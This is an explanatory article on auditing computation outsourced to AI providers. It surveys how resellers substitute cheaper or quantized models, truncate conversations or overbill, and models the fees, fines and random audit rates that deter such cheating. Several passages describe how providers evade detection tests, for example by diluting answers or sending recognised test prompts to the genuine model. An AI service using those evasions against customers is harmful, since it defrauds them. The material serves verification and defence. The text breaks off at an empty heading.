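# Random audits and costly verification of computation outsourced to AI systems

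## Why delegated computation is hard to check, and why a worker might cheat

A firm that wants answers from a large language model rarely runs the model itself. It sends each question to a provider, names the model it wants, and pays by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Nothing in the text it gets back shows which model wrote it, so the provider could use a smaller model, charge for the large one, and keep the difference.

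Computer scientists call this arrangement delegated or outsourced computation. It includes single answers, fine-tuning jobs, scientific simulations and agents that work unattended for hours. The principal delegates a computation, pays for it and wants it done correctly. The worker runs the computation for pay, and may be a model provider, an owner of GPUs (the chips on which models run), or a reseller that passes requests along. The worker collects a fee (r) for each job that nobody finds to be wrong. The honest cost (c) is what the worker spends to do the job as agreed, and the cheating gain (g), which is at most c, is what it saves by doing something else. The principal's defence is the audit, a check of one delivered result that can expose cheating. Each audit costs the principal the audit cost (γ), and the audit rate (λ) is the probability that the principal audits a given job.

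A worker that cheats can save nearly the whole cost of doing the work honestly. *KBF* (2026), a paper on identifying models by their knowledge, gives March 2026 input prices for 16 commercial model endpoints, the addresses at which providers sell access to a model. Prices range from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A reseller that owes its customer the most expensive of these models but secretly buys the cheapest saves 99% of its input costs.

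### Checking by doing the job again

Some answers are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a number several hundred digits long takes enormous effort, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) gives protein folding as an example of a result that is hard to check, because a principal who doubts it has to run the folding computation again.

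Language models are like protein folding in this respect. The direct way to check whether the named model produced this text from this question is re-execution, which means running the job again and comparing the results. Re-execution costs about as much as the original job, so γ is close to c, and a principal who re-executes every job gains nothing from paying a worker.

Often the principal cannot re-execute the computation at all. The owners of the leading commercial models keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private, so a doubtful customer can at best buy a second answer from the owner. Models also choose their words partly at random. Belenkiy and colleagues propose that the principal supply the random numbers with the job so that a second run repeats the first, but small differences in hardware and software can still prevent an exact match. In *Are You Getting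 What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off this randomness and put 100 questions to commercial services running two open models. None of the answers exactly matched those they generated from the same models on their own machines.

### Ways to cut a job short

Researchers have focused most on model substitution, in which the worker serves a cheaper or altered model in place of the one the principal paid for. The worker can replace every answer or only a fraction of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls fractional replacement "dilution". It suits a careful cheat because the worker still gains from each replaced answer while most of the answers are genuine.

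A subtler change is to lower the model's numerical precision. Providers commonly store each weight in 16 bits; quantization rounds it to 8 or 4, which saves memory and often time. Many providers disclose this in the product's name, so *Token Arena* (2026), an ongoing benchmark of AI services, penalises only undisclosed divergence. Providers may also switch models for reasons other than greed. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to whichever variant has capacity, though this is no better for a customer who planned around a particular model.

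The worker can also run the right computation but leave part of it out. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, describe "silent truncation", in which a reseller drops part of a long conversation or cuts off the reply because of its own hidden limits. In a training job, the worker can skip steps. A customer who orders 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and gets 7,000 still receives a model that runs and has the right size. The 2026 field studies tested answers and bills but not training runs, so they don't show how often workers skip training steps.

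### What a buyer can see from outside

Cai and colleagues first tested the hardest case, telling a model from its own quantized copy. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several open models. The classifiers picked the right version about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had reached about 98% accuracy between different models and around 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the full-precision Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%, so exam scores didn't help either. Even if nobody can tell the copy apart, the customer paid for the original, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantization may change a model's safety or biases, which an average exam score would not reveal.

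Cheating is harder to detect when a provider uses the quantized copy for only some of its answers. The same team tried a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider.

The tests have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, introduces a test that corrects for settings honest providers vary without disclosing, then scores how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced by a substitute model's, two older tests detected nothing when their thresholds had to tolerate the same honest variation. The new test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial setups. In one of the other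 three, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The substitute in that setup was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own platform, which is the kind of substitute a sensible cheat would choose. The new test requires the model's weights, so it does not help customers of closed models.

Field studies have tested resellers of those closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services for their experiments, and tested three of the services closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to set questions with those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the team tried the method on endpoints it had set up itself, the check wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5%, so error alone is unlikely to explain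 11 failures. Still, the team treats a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not as proof. Its results for Gemini-2.5-flash show why. The model scored 83.82% on a medical exam through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers, yet the check identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. Either the check missed something or the resellers had altered something other than the model.

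Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial resellers with a different fingerprinting method. It identified 97% of official GPT-5 replies as GPT-5. Across the resellers, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. Most of the bills they checked matched the published prices, but one reseller charged 62.8% more than its own prices and token counts implied.

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual and reasoning questions that the official models get right and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave noticeably worse answers for at least one of the models, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The sample was small and picked by hand, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so a low price is at best a weak sign of worse answers.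 The evidence against some individual resellers is stronger. One cheap reseller's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly where the official service answered all of them, and it did about as badly when the team retested it within three weeks. A reseller that passed may still have cheated, because in simulations where a related model, Luna, replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

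All three field studies use the official service as their baseline, so they give good reason to distrust some resellers but don't show whether the model companies themselves serve what they advertise. The studies can't establish for certain what ran behind any endpoint, because hidden instructions or a different search tool can also make answers worse.

Testing of this kind costs almost nothing. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to pick a random letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they pick most often. A set of 250 requests costs between $0.003 and $0.048. However, harmless changes in settings can cause false alarms, and a reseller that recognises the test questions can send only those to the genuine model. A random audit of ordinary jobs prevents this evasion as long as the worker cannot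 tell, while doing the work, which jobs the principal will check.

### From SETI@home to two kinds of cheat

The problem is older than language models. SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, sent radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signs of alien intelligence. Volunteers earned only credit on a public leaderboard, but that was enough to motivate some to tamper with the software. Britt and Lloyd (2000), in *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue*, reported that the project was open to tampering. Belenkiy and colleagues recount that one user wrote a faster version of the program whose results the official version could not reproduce, and that another version did no computation and sent back bogus results. Researchers at Stanford devised a way to verify that a volunteer's computer had done all its work, but David Anderson,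 who ran the project, told The New York Times that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

Both cheats wanted credit for less effort, so economists would call them rational. A rational worker cheats only when cheating raises its expected profit. For example, a worker asked whether a recording contains an alien signal can skip the analysis, answer "no" and almost always be right. A malicious worker is willing to lose money to get a wrong result accepted. It might be a competitor, or someone who wants a particular transaction to pass or a particular model to carry a hidden flaw.

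To deter a rational worker, the principal has to audit often enough, and be able to take enough from a worker it catches, that cheating is unprofitable. The enforceable fine (F) is the most it can in practice take from a caught worker beyond withholding the fee. If deterrence works, the audits find no cheating. A fine does not deter a malicious worker, so the principal must rely on detection, the chance of catching the particular result that matters.

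Suppose the principal audits 5% of jobs and an audit always recognises a wrong result. A worker that cheats on 100 jobs in a row has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, but one that corrupts a single job has a 95% chance, and raising the fine doesn't change that chance. Real audits also misjudge results. The detection rate (d) is the probability that an audit judges a wrong result to be wrong, and the false-flag rate (f) is the probability that it judges an honest result to be wrong.

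### Commitments, and the other checks on offer

Random audits need a way to stop a worker from changing its records after it learns what the principal will check. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, even a slight change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. A worker can therefore send the hash of its records now and the records later. The principal then hashes the records it receives and compares the result with the hash sent earlier. A short string that fixes data now and allows parts of it to be revealed and checked later is called a commitment.

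To be able to reveal one piece without the rest, the worker hashes each piece separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one string, the commitment, remains. The worker can later hand over any piece with the few neighbouring hashes that the principal needs to recompute the commitment. For a million pieces, twenty hashes are enough.

Belenkiy and colleagues use a hash to catch workers that guess instead of computing. Their worker must return its answer with a single hash of all its intermediate results. A lazy worker can easily guess that the answer is "no", but it has virtually no chance of guessing the hash. If no shortcut leads to the intermediate results, a worker that does a fraction δ of the full computation gets the hash right with a probability of only about δ. Somebody still has to check the hash, because a worker can also hash made-up results.

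The simplest way to check a result is to re-run the computation. The principal can also give the same job to several workers and compare their results, which works as long as they do not collude. Alternatively, the worker can compute and attach a cryptographic proof that lets the principal confirm the computation quickly without repeating it, though producing the proof for large models takes a great deal of computation.

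With hardware attestation, the worker runs the job in a sealed-off part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of which program and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. The principal has to trust the chip maker's design and its care with the signing keys, instead of the worker's honesty. The method also requires a worker willing to offer it and a published record of what the genuine program and weights look like. Wu and colleagues note that checking the computation does not by itself protect the answer from a reseller that edits it before it reaches the customer.

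## How often to audit so that cheating does not pay

Suppose a job costs the worker c = 400 to do, the principal pays r = 400 for it, and the principal can collect a further F = 600 from a worker it catches cheating. The worker can either do the job or send back made-up output and risk an audit.

Honest work earns r − c. A worker that does nothing has no costs. With probability 1 − λ nobody audits the job and the worker keeps the fee, and with probability λ the principal withholds the fee and takes the fine. On average the idle worker earns

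(1 − λ)r − λF.

Honest work pays at least as well when r − c ≥ (1 − λ)r − λF. The fee on each side cancels, which leaves

λ(r + F) ≥ c.

The left side is what the idle worker expects to lose through audits, and the right side is what it saves. With the numbers above, λ must be at least 400/1,000, or 0.4. At that rate an idle worker gains 400 on 60% of its jobs and loses 600 on the other 40%, so it averages zero, the same as an honest worker whose fee only covers its costs. If the principal could not collect a fine, it would have to audit every job.

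Most cheats do some of the work, and real audits miss some of them. A worker that saves g still spends c − g, and an audit exposes its wrong result with probability d, so it earns (1 − λd)r − λdF − (c − g) on average. Comparing this with r − c gives the general deterrence condition:

λd(r + F) ≥ g.

If a substitute model saves the worker 300 and audits recognise 80% of the substituted answers, the principal has to audit at least 37.5% of jobs. Mixing a few substituted answers in with genuine ones defeated several of the statistical tests described above, but it does not help the worker here because the condition applies to each job separately. If substituting an answer on one job loses money on average, it does so however rarely the worker tries it. False flags weaken deterrence because an honest worker then risks the same loss with probability λf, so d in the condition becomes d − f.

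### Shortcuts that are usually right

The detection rate depends partly on what the worker does instead of the job. Belenkiy and colleagues model a lazy worker with a shortcut that gives the right answer with probability q and costs anything from zero up to c. Their audit compares answers, so it exposes the shortcut only when the answer is wrong. The principal therefore catches the worker with probability p = λ(1 − q), and the worker expects to earn

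r(1 − p) − Fp − cost(q).

Their first theorem gives the minimum ratio of the fine F to the fee r. Let ε be the lowest accuracy the principal will accept, and let p = λ(1 − ε). If F/r ≥ (1 − p)/p, a rational worker returns right answers at least a fraction ε of the time.

The proof starts by rearranging the inequality to p(r + F) ≥ r. A shortcut with accuracy below ε has a higher chance of exposure, p′, so p′(r + F) is greater than r. The worker's expected income, r − p′(r + F), is then negative even if the shortcut costs nothing to run, so the worker would do better to refuse the job. A rational worker that accepts the job will therefore use the cheapest method with accuracy of at least ε.

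The proof compares cheating with refusing the job, whereas the deterrence condition compares cheating with honest work. Belenkiy and colleagues chose to compare cheating with refusal because workers value their resources differently and the principal can't know their costs. When the fee exceeds the gain from cheating, the principal therefore needs a larger fine than it would if it knew those costs.

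The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because the worker is free to use any shortcut that meets the accuracy target. Raising the target towards 100% drives p towards zero and the necessary fine towards infinity. With a fee of 400 and an audit rate of 0.4, these are the fines at which a free shortcut stops being profitable:

| Shortcut is right | Chance of exposure per job | Fine needed |
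|---|---|---|
| never | 40% | 600 |
| 90% of the time | 4% | 9,600 |
| 99% of the time | 0.4% | 99,600 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.04% | 999,600 |

More auditing does not solve this. Suppose the principal audits every job, the fine is still 600, and the worker always answers "no" to a question whose answer is "no" 99% of the time. Over 100 jobs the worker collects 99 fees and pays one fine, for a profit of 39,000, while an honest worker makes nothing. The one wrong answer may be the signal the principal was searching for. The same problem arises when a principal orders yes-or-no labels from an expensive model and a cheap model agrees with it on nearly all of them. Belenkiy and colleagues' remedy is the hash of intermediate results described earlier.

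### Why random audits beat fixed ones

Economists had worked out much of this reasoning for crime, insurance and taxes. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from an offence with what the same time and resources would earn elsewhere. For offenders who care only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, an expected punishment of $100.

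Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one party knows the outcome and the other must pay to learn it. For instance, a lender can't see a firm's profits without an audit. Townsend first considered contracts that specify in advance which reports trigger an audit. The best of these resemble ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits it only when it reports that it can't pay.

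He then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose profits are either good or bad, and every report of bad profits triggers an audit. A firm that had a good year and reported a bad one would certainly lose everything, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. The parties can therefore skip some of the audits at random without tempting the firm to lie. The firm keeps the money saved, and the lender is no worse off.

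If the principal in the example audits every job, a worker that cheats loses 1,000 to save 400, which is a far larger loss than deterrence requires. If an audit costs 200, cutting the audit rate from 1 to 0.4 reduces the average cost of auditing from 200 to 80 per job. The principal has to choose the audited jobs at random. If it always audited the first 40 jobs in every 100, it would spend the same amount, but a worker that knew the rule would cheat on the other 60.

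In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) reached a similar result for a tax collector who can't see what taxpayers own. In their model, efficient schemes generally use random audits, and taxpayers found honest in an audit never pay more than they would have without it, and often get a rebate. The rebate works because only honest taxpayers can collect it. A principal could copy this by paying a fee of 300 for every job it doesn't find wrong, plus a bonus of 300 for passing an audit. At an audit rate of one third, an honest worker still receives 400 on average and a worker that does nothing averages zero, so the principal can audit a third of the jobs instead of 40% for the same total pay.

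### When the principal cannot bind itself

All of this assumes that the principal will carry out the audits it has announced. But Border and Sobel point out that if the scheme works, the principal already knows what an audit will find. Each audit costs 200 and uncovers nothing, so the principal would like to skip it, and the worker may be unable to tell if it does. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that randomness makes it extremely difficult to monitor whether a principal is keeping to its policy.

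Game theorists call the resulting contest an inspection game. Suppose that accepting a wrong result costs the principal 2,000, that an audit always exposes a cheat, and that neither side can commit in advance. If the worker is sure to be honest, the principal stops auditing. The worker then cheats, so the principal starts auditing again, and the worker becomes honest again. *Inspection and crime prevention (2013)* explains that one side always wants to change its choice, so in the only equilibrium both sides act at random.

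Let x be the probability that the worker cheats. An audit costs 200. If it exposes a cheat, the principal avoids the loss of 2,000, keeps the fee of 400 and collects the fine of 600, a total of 3,000. The principal is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 3,000x = 200, so x is 1/15, or about 6.7%. The principal would audit every job if the worker cheated more often than that, and none if it cheated less often. The principal has to audit at a rate of 0.4, because at any other rate the worker would either always cheat or never cheat.

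*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that, oddly, each side's probability in this equilibrium depends only on the other side's payoffs. Halving the audit cost to 100 leaves the audit rate at 0.4 but halves the cheating, to 3.3%. A larger fine mainly reduces the number of audits. If the fine goes to a third party instead of the principal, the worker cheats 8.3% of the time (200/2,400) whether the fine is 600 or 6,000. The paper also notes that the solution requires perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise to keep each other indifferent. Few real workers are likely to do that, so the 6.7% figure is better read as a sign that some cheating persists than as a forecast of how much.

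Insurers face the same problem. According to *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, when an insurer can't credibly commit to auditing claims, the policyholder's best strategy is to lie some of the time.

### What commitment changes

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who announces a random schedule and is bound to follow it. The inspector uses essentially the same probabilities as without this commitment, but the inspected party now obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, and the inspector is better off.

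In the example, a principal committed to auditing 40% of jobs spends 80 per job on audits and receives honest work. Without commitment, it spends the same 80, loses another 80 on average by accepting wrong results, and recovers about 27 in withheld fees and fines. Its net cost is then 133 per job, and one job in fifteen yields no usable result.

At exactly 40%, though, the worker has no reason to prefer honesty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that once the principal commits to an audit policy, the people it audits settle on whichever equilibrium hurts the principal most. In one example, half of the applicants for a benefit qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher payment loses 4. At an audit rate of one quarter, the applicants who qualify for 1 do equally well by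 lying and by telling the truth. If they all lie, the principal's payoff is 1/4. At any rate slightly above one quarter, they all tell the truth, and the payoff rises to almost 15/8.

A principal should therefore audit slightly more often than the break-even rate. In the running example, auditing 41% of jobs instead of 40% costs an extra 2 per job and makes honest work worth 10 more than idleness.

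Das and colleagues also found that the principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the pattern of reports it receives, provided that no single applicant can noticeably change the pattern and that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. The principal can then use fixed rates, which are easier to announce and easier for outsiders to check. Full deterrence is not always the best policy, however, because when most applicants qualify for the highest payment, auditing enough of them to deter the few who don't can cost more than paying the false claims.

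If the principal has a fixed number of audits and the worker can see when it uses them, nothing deters cheating after the last one. Suppose the principal has one audit for ten jobs, and the worker loses as much by being caught cheating as it would gain by getting away with it. Under von Stengel's formula, the principal should audit the first job with probability 1/11. If it has not yet used the audit, it should check the second with probability 1/10, and so on up to 1/3 for the ninth job and certainty for the tenth. To keep the worker from knowing when the audit is gone, the principal can wait until it has received all ten results before choosing which job to audit.

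Some principals can commit to an audit policy by delegating the audit decision. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it delegates tax audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. Dealing with the same workers repeatedly can also help a principal commit, because it gives the principal a reputation to protect.

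Commitment has a drawback too, because it prevents the principal from responding to what the worker does. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, examine cases in which enforcement can repair the harm as well as punish the violation. In those cases, an enforcer may prefer to wait and match its effort to the violations. An audit that stops a wrong result before anyone uses it is enforcement of this kind. In the running example, commitment still costs less, at 80 per job against 133.

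### Why not a tiny audit rate and an enormous fine

If only the product λ(r + F) matters, the principal can cut its audits almost to nothing by raising the fine. With r = c = 400 and an audit cost of 200, the figures are:

| Fine | Audit rate needed | Audit spending per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 600 | 40% | 80 |
| 3,600 | 10% | 20 |
| 39,600 | 1% | 2 |

Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the fine is very high. Townsend noted that if punishment had no limit, the audit rate could approach zero but never reach it, because without audits nothing would discourage cheating. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the principal in their model, but audits in that model are always accurate.

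The most obvious limit on the fine is the worker's wealth. Border and Sobel cap payments at what the agent owns, and add that the law also limits what a principal may do to an agent. If a contract sets a fine of 39,600 but the worker has only 600 to lose, the principal can collect only 600. A principal who relies on the stated fine and audits 1% of jobs gives a worker that does nothing an average profit of 390 per job. Belenkiy and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving jobs only to workers with enough credit to pay the fine, but a very large fine then excludes most potential workers.

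Large fines also fall on honest workers. Suppose audits wrongly flag 1% of honest results. With a fine of 600 and an audit rate of 40%, an honest worker loses 1,000 about once in 250 jobs. With a fine of 39,600 and an audit rate of 1%, it loses 40,000 about once in 10,000 jobs. The average loss is 4 per job in both cases, but a small firm might not survive losing 40,000 at once. A principal that keeps the fines also has more to gain from a false accusation when fines are larger. Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, and an arbitrator deciding whether a GPU owner cheated might hesitate for the same reason.

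The assumption that only averages matter is doubtful. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in American states which found that offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means that they like risk, and the best policy for such offenders combines a real chance of conviction with a finite punishment. A company that can declare bankruptcy has a similar reason to gamble, because it keeps all its gains but does not bear all of a very large loss.

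Raising the fine is more useful if the principal keeps auditing at the same rate, because the larger fine can then limit even some malicious workers. Belenkiy and colleagues consider a malicious worker that has to pay its fines out of its fees, and they ignore its computing costs. With an audit rate of 40% and a fine of 600, this worker can return only wrong results and still break even. With a fine of 3,600 at the same audit rate, it runs out of money if more than a quarter of its results are wrong, so the principal accepts wrong results on at most 15% of jobs. This limit does not apply to a malicious worker with outside funding.

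Stigler raises the different objection that punishing every offence as severely as possible removes the reason to prefer small offences to large ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a worker that faces the maximum fine for quantizing a model without permission may as well skip the job. Smaller fines for smaller cheats do not necessarily require more audits. Suppose quantization saves the worker 100, an audit can recognise it, and the principal already audits 40% of jobs. Withholding the fee of 400 is then enough to deter quantization, since the expected loss of 160 exceeds the saving.

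## Choosing the fee, the fine and the audit rate at least total cost

Many combinations of fee, fine and audit rate satisfy the deterrence condition, and some cost the principal much more than others. Suppose again that an honest job costs the worker 400 and that the principal can collect a fine of 600. The principal can pay 400 and audit 40% of jobs, or pay 600 and audit a third of them. The higher fee costs an extra 200 per job but saves one audit per fifteen jobs, so it is worth paying only if an audit costs more than 3,000.

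Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014), in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*, worked out the cheapest combination for a single worker. They assume that the worker is rational and that audits never misjudge a result. The principal minimises its expected cost per job, r + γλ, within these limits:

- The fee must be high enough for the worker to take the job: r ≥ H.
- Honest work must pay at least as well as cheating: λ(r + F) ≥ K.
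- The fee can't exceed R, the most the principal can pay for one job.
- The fine can't exceed F.
- The audit rate can't exceed Λ, the principal's audit capacity.

H is the cost of doing the work honestly plus whatever profit the worker could make from other offers. K measures how tempting the worker's best shortcut is, and equals the gain from cheating divided by the probability that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. For example, a shortcut that costs 175 instead of 400 and is right half the time has a K of 225/0.5, or 450. A blind guess that is always wrong saves the full 400 but is easier to deter, because its K is only 400.

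A principal that receives 1,000 jobs a day and can re-run 700 of them has a Λ of 0.7. The audited jobs have to be random, so Pham and colleagues suggest picking jobs at random and queueing them, rather than checking whichever job arrives when the machine becomes free. A real queue has limited room, so the usable audit rate is somewhat lower than the machine's full capacity.

### Paying more or auditing more

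The fine is easy to choose. An honest worker never pays it in this model, so raising it costs the principal nothing, and the best contract always sets it at F. That leaves the fee and the audit rate, which both cost money. The lowest audit rate that keeps the worker honest is K/(r + F), so the total cost is

r + γK/(r + F).

Raising the fee by 1 adds 1 to the first term and cuts the second, the audit cost, by about γK/(r + F)². This lowers total cost as long as r + F is below √(γK), and raises it beyond that point.

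Pham and colleagues illustrate this with H = c = 400, K = 450, γ = 1,200 and Λ = 0.7. An audit can cost three times as much as the job if, for example, the principal re-runs the job on a very reliable but expensive cloud service. √(γK) is about 735, so if the fine is at least 335, a fee of 400 brings r + F to at least 735. The principal then pays the minimum fee and audits only as often as it needs to. With a fine of 600, it audits 45% of jobs and spends 940 per job, including 540 on audits.

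If the fine is below 335, the principal raises the fee to make up the difference. With a fine of 100, it pays a fee of about 635 and audits 61% of jobs, for a total cost of about 1,370. Keeping the fee at 400 would mean auditing 90% of jobs, which exceeds the principal's capacity and would bring the total cost to 1,480. Raising the fee compensates for the lower fine because a worker that is caught loses the fee, and so loses 635 instead of 400.

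| Fine | Fee | Audit rate | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 735 | 61% | 1,470 |
| 100 | 635 | 61% | 1,370 |
| 335 | 400 | 61% | 1,135 |
| 600 | 400 | 45% | 940 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 19% | 625 |

Real penalties vary as widely as those in the table. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus up to $100, while China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. A computing contract with a fine of five times the fee, the low end of the Chinese range, would cost less than half as much as one with a fine of 100.

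A cap on the fee can rule out this solution. Suppose the principal can pay at most 500. If the fine is 200, the least-cost fee is 535, so the principal has to pay 500 instead and audit slightly more, at 64%. This adds less than 2 to the cost per job. If the fine is 100, however, the principal would have to audit 75% of jobs even at the maximum fee. It can audit only 70%, so no contract within these limits will keep the worker honest.

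If the audit cost γ is at most K/Λ² (about 918 here), the principal would rather audit more than pay a higher fee, and it raises the fee only when it runs out of audit capacity. Suppose an audit costs 200 and the fine is 100. With unlimited capacity, the principal would pay a fee of 400 and audit 90% of jobs, for a total of 580. If it can audit only 70% of jobs, it has to raise the fee to 543, and the total rises to 683. Extra audit capacity would save this principal up to 103 per job, but the principal with expensive audits would leave it unused.

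Proposition 1 of the paper collects these cases:

| Case | Fee | Audit rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine is large enough for the minimum fee | H | K/(H + F) | H + γK/(H + F) |
| Smaller fine, expensive audits | √(γK) − F | √(K/γ) | 2√(γK) − F |
| Smaller fine, expensive audits, fee at its cap | R | K/(R + F) | R + γK/(R + F) |
| Smaller fine, cheap audits | K/Λ − F | Λ | K/Λ + γΛ − F |
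| R + F is less than K/Λ | none | none | no contract works |

"Large enough" in the first row means at least √(γK) − H when audits are expensive and at least K/Λ − H when they are cheap.

### When to do the job oneself

With a fine of 100, the contract costs 1,370 per job. But an audit here means running the job again, so the principal could do the work itself for 1,200. Suppose it has the capacity to run every job (Λ = 1) and does a share x of them itself. Its average cost is 1,200x + 1,370(1 − x), which is lowest when x is 1. With a fine of 600, the contract costs only 940 per job, and the average cost is lowest when x is 0. A mix never costs less than the cheaper option, so the principal should outsource everything or nothing. In this example, outsourcing becomes cheaper once the fine exceeds about 270.

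This is Proposition 3, and Pham and colleagues extend it to principals that can't run every job themselves, concluding that they should outsource all of their work. Their stated constraints do not seem to support this. In the same example, with a fine of 100 and a capacity of 0.7, a principal that does 20% of the jobs itself and outsources the rest on the terms above runs about 69% of all jobs, including audits, which is within its capacity. Its average cost is about 1,336, against 1,370 for outsourcing everything. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore reliable if the principal could do all the work itself, or if the contract costs less than doing the job. Otherwise the principal should do some of the work itself if it has spare capacity.

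The principal can also cut its costs by making shortcuts less useful. Pham and colleagues do this with Belenkiy and colleagues' hash of intermediate results. If faking those results costs more than the honest cost multiplied by the fake's chance of success, no shortcut is better than sometimes doing the work and sometimes guessing. K then falls to the honest cost, here from 450 to 400. With a fine of 600, the audit rate falls from 45% to 40% and the total from 940 to 880. The saving of 60 has to cover the cost of the hashing. That cost is usually small, but if the job is itself to hash a long string, hashing the intermediate steps costs at least as much as the job.

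### Paying audited and unaudited work differently

So far the worker has received the same fee whether or not the principal audited its result. Pham and colleagues also consider paying more for a job that passes an audit than for an unaudited one. This resembles the rebates for honest taxpayers in Border and Sobel's model. From here on K = H = c, because the worker returns its intermediate results and has no better offer.

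An unaudited worker collects the same fee whether it cheated or not, so only the difference in pay between passing an audit and failing it deters cheating. The principal should therefore set the reward for passing and the fine for failing at their maximums, R and F. Honesty then requires λ(R + F) ≥ c, so the lowest audit rate that deters cheating is c/(R + F). The principal sets the unaudited fee at cF/(R + F − c), so that an honest worker's average pay just covers its costs.

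Since the worker receives c on average and the principal spends γλ on audits, the total cost is

c + γc/(F + R).

Proposition 4 in the paper gives a different formula for the total cost, c(1 + (γ + c − R)/(F + R)), which appears to be a mistake. With c = 400, γ = 1,200, F = 600 and R = 1,000, the principal audits a quarter of jobs, at an average cost of 300 per job. The printed formula gives a total of 550. After the audit cost, that would leave the worker an average of 250 for work that costs it 400, so it would refuse the job. The derivation above gives a total of 700. The paper's audit rate and fees agree with the derivation.

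With R = 1,000, the two ways of paying compare as follows:

| Fine | Total cost with one fee | Fee for unaudited work | Audit rate | Total cost with two fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386 | 0 | 40% | 880 |
| 100 | 1,286 | 57 | 36% | 836 |
| 600 | 880 | 200 | 25% | 700 |

Using two fees instead of one saves the most when fines are small and audits are expensive. With a fine of 100, outsourcing under a single fee costs more than the 1,200 the principal would spend doing the computation itself, but under two fees it costs much less than that. With two fees and no fine, the worker earns nothing on 60% of its jobs and 1,000 on each of the others, an arrangement Pham and colleagues compare to a lottery.

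Paying workers more when they pass an audit gives the principal a new reason to cheat. With a fine of 600, each audit costs the principal 1,200, plus an extra 800 in fees if the worker passes. If it secretly stopped auditing, it would pay 200 per job instead of an average of 700, and the worker would lose 200 on every job. Since random audits are hard to monitor, Pham and colleagues let the workers generate the random numbers that decide what the principal must do with each job. The workers learn the outcome afterwards and can take the principal to court if it didn't comply.

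The principal can remove its own temptation to skip audits by paying more for unaudited work than for work that passes an audit. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a 1991 result by the economist Jost, in which the principal either carries out an inspection or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost, so it saves nothing by skipping one. If an audit costs 200 and the fine is 600, the principal could pay 290 for a job that passes an audit and 490 for an unaudited job, spending 490 either way. An audit rate of 45% keeps the worker honest, and the total is only 10 more than under the cheapest contract with a single fee. The method fails when audits are very expensive. If an audit costs 1,200, the principal would spend at least 1,200 on every job, as much as doing the work itself.

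### Workers that dislike risk

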